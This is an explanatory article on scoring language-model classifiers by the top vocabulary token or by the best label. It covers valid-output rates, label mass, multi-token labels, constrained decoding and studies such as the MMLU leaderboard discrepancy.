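# Scoring a language-model classifier by its top token or by its best label

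## How a prompted model becomes a classifier, and two ways to score it

Text classification means assigning text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". Researchers long did this by collecting labelled examples and training a separate program for each task. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) date the shift away from this practice to 2019, when researchers began to give a general-purpose language model the task as ordinary text and read the category from the model's continuation.

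A language model, though, gives a score to each of the many thousands of words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and only a few of those are category names, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as the answer. Under unrestricted scoring, the answer is the highest-scoring item in the whole vocabulary, and anything other than the correct category name is wrong. Under restricted scoring, the answer is the highest-scoring category name, and all other items are ignored. The same output can therefore be wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

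### From text to scores

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary, written V here, is its fixed list of tokens, often 50,000 to 200,000 long. Most common English words are single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, while rarer words take several. Words that differ only in capitalisation, such as "positive" and "Positive", can be separate entries in V.

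Given some text, the model computes one number for every token in V. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write out the last step: the network condenses the text into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each row yields one logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If u(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

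P(v) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w)), with the sum running over every token w in V.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which softmax converts logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Chat products more often draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, because greedy text tends to be repetitive. For classification, greedy decoding has the advantage that the same input gives the same prediction on every run. Unrestricted scoring, in its basic form, is one step of greedy decoding.

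### Turning a prompt into a classifier

A prompt is the text a user supplies for the model to continue. To classify with a model, the user writes a prompt that makes a category name a likely next word. The tokens that stand for the classes are called label words, and the K label words form the label set L. Label words don't have to be descriptive. One of Jurafsky and Martin's sentiment prompts offers the choices "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" and ends with an opening parenthesis, which strongly suggests that "P" or "N" comes next.

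Users can also put demonstrations, which are labeled examples, in the prompt before the item they want classified. According to Jurafsky and Martin, demonstrations help mainly by showing the task and the answer format, and less by showing which answers are right.

How much of this a model needs depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model received the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued with "The small dog crossed the road." An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests paired with suitable responses, so it will usually attempt the task, but it may not begin with the bare answer. If a user asks a chat model who wrote *The Origin of Species*, Jurafsky and Martin expect the next token to be "Charles", or perhaps "The".

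### One review under both rules

Suppose the prompt is this:

> Review: The plot drags in places, but I left the cinema smiling.
> Sentiment:

L contains "positive" and "negative", so K is 2, and the correct label is "positive". The table gives invented scores for the five most probable next tokens. All other tokens in the vocabulary have a combined probability of 0.11.

| Rank | Token | Label word? | Logit | Probability |
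|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | no | 5.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | positive | yes | 4.49 | 0.24 |
| 3 | It | no | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| 4 | negative | yes | 3.39 | 0.08 |
| 5 | mixed | no | 2.92 | 0.05 |

Unrestricted scoring takes the top row, "The", as the prediction. This is not the correct label word, so the model gets no credit. Restricted scoring compares only rows 2 and 4, where "positive" ranks above "negative", so the model gets the item right.

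As formulas, with argmax meaning "the item for which the following quantity is largest", the two predictions are

unrestricted: ŷ = argmax u(v) over all v in V

restricted: ŷ = argmax u(c) over all c in L

In both cases the evaluator then checks whether ŷ equals the correct label. The formulas use logits, but probabilities would give the same predictions. The exponential function is increasing, and softmax divides every token's value by the same total, so the tokens keep their order. Dividing all the logits by a positive constant, called the temperature, before the softmax also preserves the order. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the same word remains the most probable when a temperature of 0.5 spreads the probabilities to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and when a temperature of 10 flattens them to 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23.

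Many researchers rescale the label probabilities to add up to 1. Kwon and colleagues, for example, divide each label's probability by the sum over L. For the review above, this gives 0.24/0.32 = 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative". "Positive" still wins, but the rescaled figures don't show that "The" was more probable than either label.

The term "greedy decoding" can refer to either rule. Kwon and colleagues use it for an argmax over the label set, while Jurafsky and Martin use it for an argmax over all of V. To tell which rule a paper used, it is safer to check the set its argmax runs over than to rely on the name.

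### Invalid outputs and label mass

The prediction "The" is an invalid output, meaning an unrestricted prediction outside the label set. The valid-output rate is the share of test items whose unrestricted prediction is in the label set. If a test set has ten reviews, including this one, and the top token is a label word for six of them and the correct label for five of those six, the valid-output rate is 60%. Accuracy among valid outputs excludes the other four reviews, so it is five out of six, or 83%. Unrestricted accuracy is five out of ten, or 50%. Restricted accuracy can't be calculated from these figures, because it also depends on how the model ranked the two labels on the four reviews with invalid outputs.

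Label mass is a finer measure, because it uses the probabilities themselves. It is the total probability of the label set:

label mass = Σ P(c), with the sum running over every c in L.

For the review it is 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32. Evaluators typically average it over a test set.

These quantities can differ widely in real data. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments mainly on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers matched the first content token of each output against two label words, ignoring capitalisation. In one setting, with the labels "right" and "left", between 37% and 80% of a model's outputs matched neither. Among the remaining outputs, accuracy was between 0.90 and 1.00. The share of outputs matching the positive label was low in that setting because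 the model so often produced some third word, but it might have looked like a bias towards the other label.

Such third words can be attempts at the task. In the same experiments, Qwen3.5 sometimes answered "wrong" or "middle" after only a few demonstrations, where the labels were "right" and "left". The researchers deliberately counted these answers as invalid. Likewise, the token "mixed" in the invented table is a sensible description of a review but is not one of the labels.

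### Producing a label and ranking the labels

Under unrestricted scoring, a prediction is correct only if the model gives the correct label word a higher probability than every other token in V, including the other labels in L as well as articles, pronouns, synonyms and line breaks. Restricted scoring compares only the labels in L, so it doesn't matter whether any label word was likely at that point in the text.

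Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example from a multiple-choice test, where the label words are the letters A to D. The correct letter has the highest probability of the four, but the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote". An evaluation program that compares only the four letters marks the model correct, while one that generates an answer and compares it with the correct letter marks it wrong. The example is drawn from two programs that researchers were using on the same exam, the MMLU benchmark.

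A wrong first token can also be ambiguous. Unlike "Zygote", "The" could open the sentence "The sentiment is positive." Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, point out that a model's first token may be a preamble to the label. Many evaluators therefore let the model write a longer answer and search that for a label. This test is still essentially unrestricted, since the model has to produce the label unaided, but it is more lenient than checking one token. *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) treats next-token probabilities and the label found in generated text as the two usual approaches to classification without demonstrations, and finds both incomplete. The first uses only one position, and the second uses only one of the many continuations the model could have written.

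Label words that take several tokens need a further definition. In the Llama models that *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) examines, "SUPPORTS" breaks into three tokens (S, UPPORT, S) and "REFUTES" into two (REF, UTES). The usual remedy is sequence scoring, which compares the probabilities of whole label strings:

log P(label) = Σ log P(tᵢ), where each token tᵢ of the label is conditioned on the prompt and on the label's earlier tokens.

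The researchers also kept the first-token probabilities because, in rare cases, the most probable first token belonged to one label and the most probable full string to the other. With some label sets, the first token cannot be used to tell the labels apart. For example, one of Cook and Song's datasets has the labels "very positive" and "very negative", which share their first token.

### Why evaluators pick one or the other

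Restricted scoring always returns a label, which is a large part of its appeal. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) used constrained decoding to rate how hard documents are to read, because a program can't always recover a rating from free-form text. In constrained decoding, the software masks every token that could not lead to an allowed label. When each label is a single token and the software picks the most probable token left, this gives the same prediction as restricted scoring. Malformed ratings were then impossible, and the only failures left were a model that used up its token budget before reaching the rating and a document too long for the model's input.

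Label probabilities can also measure a model's confidence. Cook and Song tested eleven models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels, and measured how well each kind of confidence score separated a model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Scores computed from label probabilities averaged 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Scores that need only the model's text, such as a stated confidence or the agreement among ten sampled answers, averaged 0.57 to 0.66.

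Unrestricted scoring needs only the model's text, which is all an evaluator gets from many commercial models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the field for token log-probabilities as always empty. OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion* that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5 series models answer requests for log-probabilities with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." An evaluator who wants open and closed models in one table may therefore have to score them all on generated text, which is also what most users see.

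Hugging Face raises the concern that comparing only the listed options may help weaker models too much, because it rules out every other answer.

An evaluator who has the probabilities can apply both rules to the same run. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, has separate task types for comparing the probabilities of answer choices and for generating text. Its *Concepts & Architecture* explains that a user can switch a task's prompt format from the command line. The probability requests alone are enough to apply both rules. Following the harness's *Custom Model Backend*, a programmer writes a function that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns the answer's log-probability and whether greedy decoding would have produced it. For the film review, the request for "positive" would return −1.43 and "no", and the request for "negative"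 would return −2.53 and "no". The restricted prediction is "positive", because it has the larger log-probability. The unrestricted output was invalid, because greedy decoding would have produced neither label. Converting the log-probabilities to probabilities and adding them gives the label mass of 0.32.

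## What follows from the definitions

If every label is a single token and an evaluator applies both rules to the same logits, simple arithmetic connects the two accuracies. A reader can use it to work out how much of a low unrestricted score could come from top tokens that are not labels, and how much must come from choosing the wrong label.

### How the two accuracies are related

Take an item whose top token is a label word. That token has a higher logit than every other token in V. Since L is part of V, it also has a higher logit than every other label, so it is the restricted prediction as well. On items with a valid output, then, the two rules always agree. (If two tokens tie for first place, both rules have to break the tie in the same way.)

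The rules can disagree only where the output is invalid. Unrestricted scoring marks all of these items wrong. Restricted scoring marks some of them right, namely those where the correct label outscores the other labels. Call the share of all test items in this last group h. Then

unrestricted accuracy = restricted accuracy − h.

The film review that had "The" as its top token and "positive" as its best label is one of the items that h counts.

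In a small experiment in *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen models classify film reviews with and without a mask that allowed only "Positive" and "Negative". Three models scored the same both ways (81.6%, 92.6% and 89.6%), so their h was zero. The fourth rose from 94.6% to 94.8% with the mask, so its h was 0.2 percentage points. The prompt told the models to return exactly one of the two words, which probably explains why h was so small. An h of zero doesn't prove that every output was valid, because some outputs may have been invalid in cases where the best label was also wrong.

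Limits on the two accuracies follow from limits on h. It can't be negative, and it can't be larger than the share of invalid outputs, which is 1 − r if r is the valid-output rate. A correct unrestricted prediction also has to be a valid one. Together these give

unrestricted accuracy ≤ the smaller of restricted accuracy and r

unrestricted accuracy ≥ restricted accuracy − (1 − r).

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) rely on part of the first line when they describe accuracy as "upper-bounded" by the valid-output rate, which they call the "task recognition ratio".

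Many papers report only unrestricted accuracy and the valid-output rate, r. Restricted accuracy must then lie between the unrestricted accuracy and the unrestricted accuracy plus (1 − r). For the ten reviews described earlier, with an unrestricted accuracy of 50% and a valid-output rate of 60%, the range is 50% to 90%.

### An example with 1,000 items

The table shows invented results for a two-class test of 1,000 items, before and after a change to the prompt or the model. The formula holds within each column because each column has its own logits.

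| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 600 | 200 |
| Correct among the valid outputs | 480 | 160 |
| Invalid outputs | 400 | 800 |
| Best label correct among the invalid outputs | 280 | 600 |
| Unrestricted accuracy | 48% | 16% |
| Accuracy among valid outputs | 80% | 80% |
| Restricted accuracy | 76% | 76% |

Unrestricted accuracy falls by two thirds, while the other two measures don't change. The rise in h from 28% to 60% accounts for the whole drop. Someone who saw only the unrestricted accuracy and the valid-output rate could tell only that restricted accuracy was between 48% and 88% before the change and between 16% and 96% after it. These ranges are too wide to show whether the model had become worse at telling the classes apart.

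The change could have happened without altering the ranking of the labels on any item. Suppose that 400 items went from valid to invalid and kept the same best labels. Of these, 320 were correct (480 minus 160). Adding them to the 280 correct items already in the invalid group gives exactly 600. Accuracy within the invalid group rises from 70% to 75%, but only because the items that moved were easier than those already there.

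Restricted accuracy can stay the same even when the model's ranking of the labels changes. A change could make the top-ranked label newly correct on 100 items and newly wrong on 100 others, and restricted accuracy would still be 76%. Only an item-by-item comparison would reveal these differences.

### Why accuracy among valid outputs can mislead

Accuracy among valid outputs stayed at 80% in the example only because the 200 items that remained valid happened to be as easy, on average, as the original 600. Its stability there doesn't show that it is a good substitute for restricted accuracy.

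Suppose instead that 190 of the 200 remaining items had been correct, again with no change in any ranking. Accuracy among valid outputs would have risen from 80% to 95%. If only 100 had been correct, it would have dropped to 50%, the level of a coin toss. Restricted accuracy would have been 76% in both cases, because the same 760 items would still have had a correct best label.

The first case seems more likely in practice. A clear-cut review probably gives one label a much higher score than any other token, so its output should stay valid under stronger label suppression than an ambiguous review's output. If so, suppressing labels will tend to raise accuracy among valid outputs. An evaluator can avoid this effect by comparing only items with valid outputs under both conditions, but the result then describes only those items. Accuracy estimates are also noisier for small groups. At 80% accuracy,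 the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 600 items and 2.8 for 200.

### Chance levels

On a test with K equally common classes, a model whose answers are unrelated to the items gets about 1/K of the items right under restricted scoring, whether it picks labels at random or always picks the same one.

When classes are unequal in size, random guessing and always choosing the most common class get different accuracies. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a hate-speech dataset in which 89% of the sentences are not hate speech. Random guessing gets 50% accuracy on it, and answering "no" every time gets 89%. A fairer comparison for such data is the baseline in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023), which uses the class frequencies as the predicted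 probabilities for every item, so its top label is always the most common class.

Unrestricted scoring has no such floor. A model that never ranks a label first scores zero, however well it orders the labels further down. If a fraction r of outputs are valid labels, picked at random, the expected accuracy is r/K. For the "after" column above, that is 10%. The actual accuracy of 16% is well above this, though far below the 50% usually called chance on a two-class test.

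When Yang and colleagues disabled one group of a model's internal components, the valid-output rate fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy could then be no higher than about 20%, even if the model still ranked the labels perfectly. That is about half the chance level of 40.48%, the average of 1/K across their seven datasets (four have two labels, two have three and one has six). Accuracy can therefore fall below chance simply because the model often doesn't produce a label.

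A score above chance is easier to interpret than a low one. Restricted accuracy is at least as high as unrestricted accuracy, so if unrestricted accuracy on balanced classes exceeds 1/K by more than sampling error, the model can tell the classes apart to some extent. Interpreting a low score also requires the valid-output rate. Suppose a two-class test gives 30% unrestricted accuracy with 90% valid outputs. Restricted accuracy is then at most 40%, which is still below chance and suggests that the model has the labels reversed.

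### Label mass and the top token

The label mass, written m here, has to be more than one half by some margin to guarantee that a label is the top token.

K labels share a probability of m, so the most probable label has at least m/K. All the other tokens together have 1 − m, so no single one of them can have more than that. A label is certain to be on top if m/K > 1 − m, which rearranges to

m > K/(K + 1).

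The threshold is 0.67 for two labels, 0.80 for four and 0.987 for 77. It can't be lowered, because if each of the K labels has a probability of 1/(K + 1) and a single other token has the rest, all K + 1 tokens tie, and any shift of probability from the labels to the other token makes the output invalid.

Below the threshold, whether the top token is a label depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. The film review had a label mass of 0.32, and its top token was "The", with 0.40. If "The" and "This" had each had 0.20 instead, "positive" would have been the top token with 0.24, and the label mass would still have been 0.32. When the model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, a label can be the top token with a probability of 0.02 or less. A low label mass therefore doesn't show that outputs were invalid.

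The average label mass over a test set limits the share of invalid outputs. With K labels, an item can have an invalid output only if at least 1/(K + 1) of its probability lies outside the label set. The share of invalid outputs is therefore at most (K + 1) times the average probability outside the set. With two labels and an average label mass of 0.95, the limit is 3 × 0.05, or 15%. With four labels it is 25%. With 77 labels the formula gives 390%, which is no limit because a share can't exceed 100%.

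Label mass, m, does not affect which label ranks first, since a model can put 0.99 of its probability on the label set and still rank a wrong label highest. It does limit the effect of synonyms, which together can receive at most 1 − m.

### Labels of several tokens

The formula depends on both rules using a single list of logits. A label of more than one token takes several steps to generate, and each step has its own list.

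The formula can fail when a label has more than one token. For example, the labels might be "complaint", which is one token, and "no issue", which is two. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "complaint" 0.45. After "no", the most likely next token is "issue", with 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 is divided among words such as "problem" and "fault". Greedy decoding produces "no issue", a valid output. Sequence scoring compares the probabilities of whole labels. It gives "no issue" 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, so it picks "complaint" at 0.45. If "no issue" is correct, the unrestricted prediction is right and the restricted one is wrong. Over many such items, unrestricted accuracy could exceed restricted accuracy, which is impossible with single-token labels.

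The formula still holds if the restricted rule is greedy decoding with a mask. If ordinary greedy decoding writes an allowed label, the top token at every step was one the mask allows, so masked decoding writes the same label. This is true for labels of any length, provided that both runs use the same rule for where the label ends.

The mask must also accept the token sequence the model uses to write the label. A tokenizer can often split one string in several ways, and some masks allow only the standard split. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares such a mask with one that accepts any split, using Qwen3-8B and sets of 500 to 5,000 allowed strings. The two masks gave identical token sequences in all 100 greedy runs at each size. Allowing only the standard split therefore seems to rarely change the output for ordinary label names, at least with that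 model.

Evaluators often prefer masked decoding because scoring every label is slow. In *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022) used it on datasets with up to 150 classes. They acknowledged that the results could differ from those of full scoring, but expected the difference to be minor because most of their labels were short and the first token usually indicated the label.

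An example in Ye, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, shows how large the difference can be. A shop's recommendation system may name only products in its catalogue, which includes "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". The first token is "soccer" with a probability of 0.6 or "used" with 0.4, so greedy decoding takes "soccer". The mask then blocks the natural continuation, "shoes", and forces "gloves". Sequence scoring would have chosen "used soccer shoes", which has a probability of 0.324, over "soccer gloves", which has only 0.06.

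The same gap appears when an evaluator computes probabilities with a mask instead of decoding. A common method arranges the labels in a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out one label. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses this method for labels such as "card_arrived", "card_declined" and "cash_transferred". At each branch it rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to 1, then multiplies the results along each path. In the shop example this gives 0.6 for the gloves and 0.36 for the shoes, which reverses their order under sequence scoring.

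Some evaluators also divide a label's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that long labels aren't penalized for their length. This can also change the winner. Suppose "REFUTES", with two tokens, has a log-probability of −1.0, and "SUPPORTS", with three, has −1.2. "REFUTES" has the higher total, but the per-token scores are −0.5 and −0.4, so "SUPPORTS" wins after the division. Cook and Song test both versions, along with a milder length correction from machine translation, which would leave "REFUTES" ahead here. They also try counting only the tokens at which the labels diverge. On their three largest label sets, this removes 88% to 96% of the decoding steps, and the results are about as good as with full labels.

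When labels are longer than one token, "restricted accuracy" can mean several things. A paper that reports it must specify which meaning it uses so that readers can apply the formula.

### Scoring only the first token

A popular way to avoid all this is to score each label by its first token. Kossen and colleagues did this on a task with the labels "objective" and "subjective". The Llama tokenizer stores "objective" as one token but splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive", so Kossen and colleagues compared the probabilities of "objective" and "subject".

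Scoring each label by its first token alone is safe under two conditions. Each label has to start with a different token, and the rest of the label has to be almost certain once that token is there. Kossen and colleagues tested the second condition with LLaMA-7B. Once "subjective" had appeared as a label in the prompt, the probability of "ive" after "subject", measured against the whole vocabulary, averaged 0.9998 over the next 12 occurrences. At that level, scoring the first token and scoring the full label can give different answers only when the probabilities of "objective" and "subject" are within 0.02% of each other.

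The 0.9998 probability of "ive" after "subject" comes from prompts that had already shown "subjective" as an answer. It might be lower if the label has not appeared in the prompt, because "subject" can also begin "subject to" or "subject matter". If it were only 0.6, the shortcut would pick the wrong string whenever "objective" had between 60% and 100% of the probability of "subject". Berrada and colleagues reuse the shortcut with Llama-2, with and without demonstrations. Their instruction names the two labels, which probably makes "ive" very likely even without demonstrations.

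The shortcut can also hide invalid outputs. If the top token is "subject", an evaluator who looks only at that token will record a valid output, even if the model would have gone on to write "subject matter".

Scoring labels by their first token can't separate labels that share one, such as "very positive" and "very negative". In *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found that first-token scores work well in practice when no labels share a first token. When some do, they take the shortest opening that distinguishes each label from the others and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens at the first position, regardless of order. "Very positive" then scores log P("very") + log P("positive").

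This separates the two "very" labels, but it would fail on a five-point sentiment scale that also includes plain "positive". The score for "positive" would be log P("positive") alone. Since log P("very") is negative, "very positive" would always score lower than "positive", so the model could never predict "very positive". Gadetsky and colleagues needed the workaround mainly for image classification with many fine-grained classes, where such overlaps may be less common.

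### Does masking ever lower accuracy?

With single-token labels, restricted accuracy can't be lower than unrestricted accuracy. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar result for sampled answers of any length. Their proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay fixed, and that the mask allows the correct answer.

At each step, the software divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by Z, their total before masking, so that they add up to 1. If the correct answer has T tokens, its probability under the mask is

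P(correct answer with mask) = P(correct answer without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where each Z belongs to one step on the way to the correct answer. No Z is larger than 1, so the division can't make the probability smaller. It makes it larger if the mask removes any token with a positive probability along the way. When a program draws its answer at random, the expected accuracy on an item is the probability of drawing the correct answer, so masking can't lower it. For the film review there is one step, and Z is the label mass of 0.32. The chance of drawing "positive" rises from 0.24 to 0.75.

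Under the proof, wrong answers can gain more probability than the correct one. In the shop example, masking raises the probability of "used soccer shoes" from 0.324 to 0.36 and that of "soccer gloves" from 0.06 to 0.6. If the shoes are the right answer, random draws are right slightly more often with the mask, as the proof requires, but greedy decoding with the mask always picks the gloves.

For this reason, the proof doesn't settle the question for greedy decoding, which always returns a single answer. Raising the correct answer's probability doesn't help if another answer is still more probable at some step. Most of the experiments in the same paper used greedy decoding, and only those on a mathematics competition used sampling. The step-by-step argument above covers part of this gap by showing that if ordinary greedy decoding writes the correct label and the mask allows it, masked greedy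 decoding will write it too. Neither argument shows that masked greedy decoding finds the most probable label, and with long labels it can do worse than sequence scoring.

Masked sampling also does worse than sampling without a mask, throwing away invalid answers and trying again. In the shop example, that method would return the shoes at least 76% of the time, compared with 36% under the mask. Ye and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods can be large when the allowed strings have little total probability. They show that, for any given total, some model and some set of strings have such a gap, but not that the gap is typical. Their remedy is to draw an answer with the mask and keep it with a probability equal to the product of its Z values. They would keep the gloves 10% of the times they are drawn and the shoes 90%, which restores the original balance between them.

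### Different prompts and lenient parsers

All these results compare two ways of scoring the same run. Evaluators often change the prompt when they change the rule. They might list lettered options for restricted scoring and ask an open question when the model writes its answer. The two prompts produce different logits, so either rule can then give the higher accuracy.

The prompt can have a substantial effect. Cook and Song found that replacing full labels with single-token identifiers, a common way to return to the simple case, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Differences can also arise after the request. In their constrained runs with JSON, a structured text format, Cook and Song supplied the opening of the reply, while in the unconstrained runs the model had to write it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses that earlier studies measured under constrained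 decoding to mismatched prompts and formats.

The parser, the program that extracts the label from the model's text, can also reverse the inequality. Suppose the correct label is "positive" and the model writes "The sentiment is positive". A parser that searches the whole text would mark this correct. Restricted scoring at the first position, where both labels are improbable, might mark it wrong because "negative" is slightly more probable there than "positive".

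Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem with JSON. Some models wrapped their answer in a code fence, the punctuation that marks a block of code in web text. Many parsers accept fenced answers, but the mask in these experiments blocked them. If the evaluator counts fenced answers as correct, the mask blocks some correct answers and the proof no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues counted fenced answers as failures because the prompt hadn't asked for a fence, and they recommend that anyone who wants to accept them also allow them in the mask.

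With single-token labels, the evaluator can make the same repair by adding every accepted spelling, such as "Positive" and "positive", to the label set. The formula then holds again if the restricted prediction is the class of the highest-scoring spelling, but it can fail if the evaluator sums the probabilities of each class's spellings. Suppose "negative" has a probability of 0.25, "positive" 0.20 and "Positive" 0.15. The top token is "negative", a valid output, but the positive class has a total of 0.35, so the two rules disagree.

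## Studies that apply different scoring rules to the same test items

For single-token labels, unrestricted accuracy equals restricted accuracy minus h, the share of items that only restricted scoring marks right. The formula doesn't give the size of h for real models. Several research groups have scored models in more than one way on the same test items. But in most of these comparisons, the prompt, the parser or the length of the scored answer changes along with the rule, so the difference in accuracy combines several effects. Most also score a whole generated label, and few score the first token alone.

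### Three programs for one exam

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there on the MMLU exam than in Meta's paper. MMLU consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, traced the difference to the software and tested eight models with three programs that administer the exam.

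The original program, by the UC Berkeley team that created MMLU, uses restricted scoring with single-token labels, comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, uses unrestricted scoring. It has the model generate an answer and checks whether that answer is the correct letter. The version of the LM Evaluation Harness that the leaderboard used at the time compared the probabilities of four complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". This is sequence scoring, which is also a restricted rule.

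| Model | Original (letters compared) | HELM (letter generated) | Harness (full answers compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-65b | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| llama-7b | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| falcon-7b | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| gpt-neox-20b | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The 15-point gap for llama-65b that caused the alarm is between two restricted rules. The original program and HELM differ by at most 2.4 points on any of the eight models, and by 0.1 on three of the four LLaMA models. All three programs put five demonstrations before each question, which makes an answer outside the four letters less likely, so h was probably small for most of these models.

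Full answers give such different results because their probability has two parts:

log P("C. The second pharyngeal arch") = log P("C") + log P(". The second pharyngeal arch" given "C").

The original program uses only the first part. The second part depends on how long and how predictable the wording is. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.50 and "C" has 0.30, but the text of option A has a probability of 0.40 given its letter, and the text of option C has 0.80. Option A scores higher by letter alone, but option C scores higher by full answer, 0.24 to 0.20. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, an option in the Harness, reduces the penalty on long answers but doesn't remove the influence of the wording.

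Scoring full answers seems to have hurt strong models and helped weak ones. The three weakest models on the original test were within 2 points of the 25% expected from random guessing, and they scored 33% to 35% on full answers. Perhaps they couldn't yet use a letter to refer to an option, but still gave sensible answers more probability than silly ones. The strong models could use the letters, and for them the answer text mostly added noise. The order at the top changed too. Falcon-40b beat llama-65b by 52.7% to 48.8% with full answers, but lost by 55.8% to 63.6% with letters.

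Falcon-7b scored 2.4 points higher when it had to generate the letter than when the program compared the four letters, and four other models also scored higher that way, by smaller margins. This can't happen if both rules use the same logits. But the prompts differed: HELM puts "Question:" before each question and an extra space in the opening instruction, and the order of the demonstrations can vary between programs. Since h can't be negative, these or other differences in set-up must have changed the gap between falcon-7b's two scores by at least 2.4 points. An effect of that size could also hide an h of 2 or 3 points in another model, so the nearly equal columns are good evidence that h was small, but they don't measure it.

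After the investigation, volunteers changed the Harness to match the original program, and the leaderboard adopted the new version.

### The same prompts under both rules

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied how much accuracy depends on trivial features of a prompt, such as a colon or a capital letter. They scored most of their models under two rules, keeping the prompt the same for both. Exact prefix matching, a slightly lenient form of unrestricted scoring, counts an output as right if it begins with the correct answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. Option ranking, which is restricted scoring, counts an answer as right if the correct option is more probable than the other valid ones.

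The test set had 53 classification tasks, 19 of them multiple choice. The main experiments used LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, with one or five demonstrations and ten randomly drawn formats for each task. Accuracy was higher overall under option ranking than under prefix matching, and it depended less on the format. The median gap between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 points under ranking and between 12 and 28 points under prefix matching, depending on the model. A single small edit, such as a different separator, changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under ranking and in 24% under prefix matching.

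This is expected from the definitions. A change of format can alter which option the model favors and whether it answers with an option at all, but ranking the options measures only the first.

Sclar and colleagues also recorded the valid-output rate, which is how often an output matched any valid option, right or wrong. They call it "centered mass" and report only its correlation with accuracy over all tasks and formats, not the rates themselves. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2, and between 0.93 and 0.96 for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Squaring these figures shows that 41% to 58% of the variation in accuracy for LLaMA-2, and 87% to 93% for Falcon, was associated with variation in the valid-output rate. So a low Falcon score under prefix matching usually meant that the model hadn't produced an option.

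Some of this correlation is unavoidable because accuracy can never exceed the valid-output rate. The figures also combine differences between tasks with differences between formats. They support the view that invalid outputs caused much of the variation, especially for Falcon, but they aren't enough to calculate h.

Accuracy under option ranking can also change greatly with small changes in prompt format, as two of the paper's tables of examples show. In one task, the model sorts a short passage by the type of stereotype in it (gender, profession, race or religion). With the headings "passage:" and "answer:", accuracy under ranking was 4.3%, and without the colons it was 82.6%. Under prefix matching the order reversed, with 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. A second task shows a similar reversal.

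If these figures come from the same model, which seems likely, unrestricted accuracy was 57 points higher than restricted accuracy on the format with colons. The ranking program probably scored the wrong form of the labels. After a colon, a model normally writes a label as a token with a leading space, which is a different token from the same word without the space. If the program compared the forms without the space, it ranked tokens that were all improbable, and their order might have had little to do with the passage. Prefix matching ignores spaces, so it would have accepted what the model wrote. The restricted score of 4.3% is also far below chance on a four-way task, which could happen if the program nearly always picked one rare class. Restricted scoring needs a label set that contains the tokens the model would use.

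The choice of model can matter more than the choice of scoring rule. OpenAI didn't give access to GPT-3.5's full logits, so Sclar and colleagues could score it only by prefix matching. Its median gap between the best and worst of 320 formats was 6.4 points, compared with 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B under the more lenient ranking rule.

### Masked decoding with 42 to 150 labels

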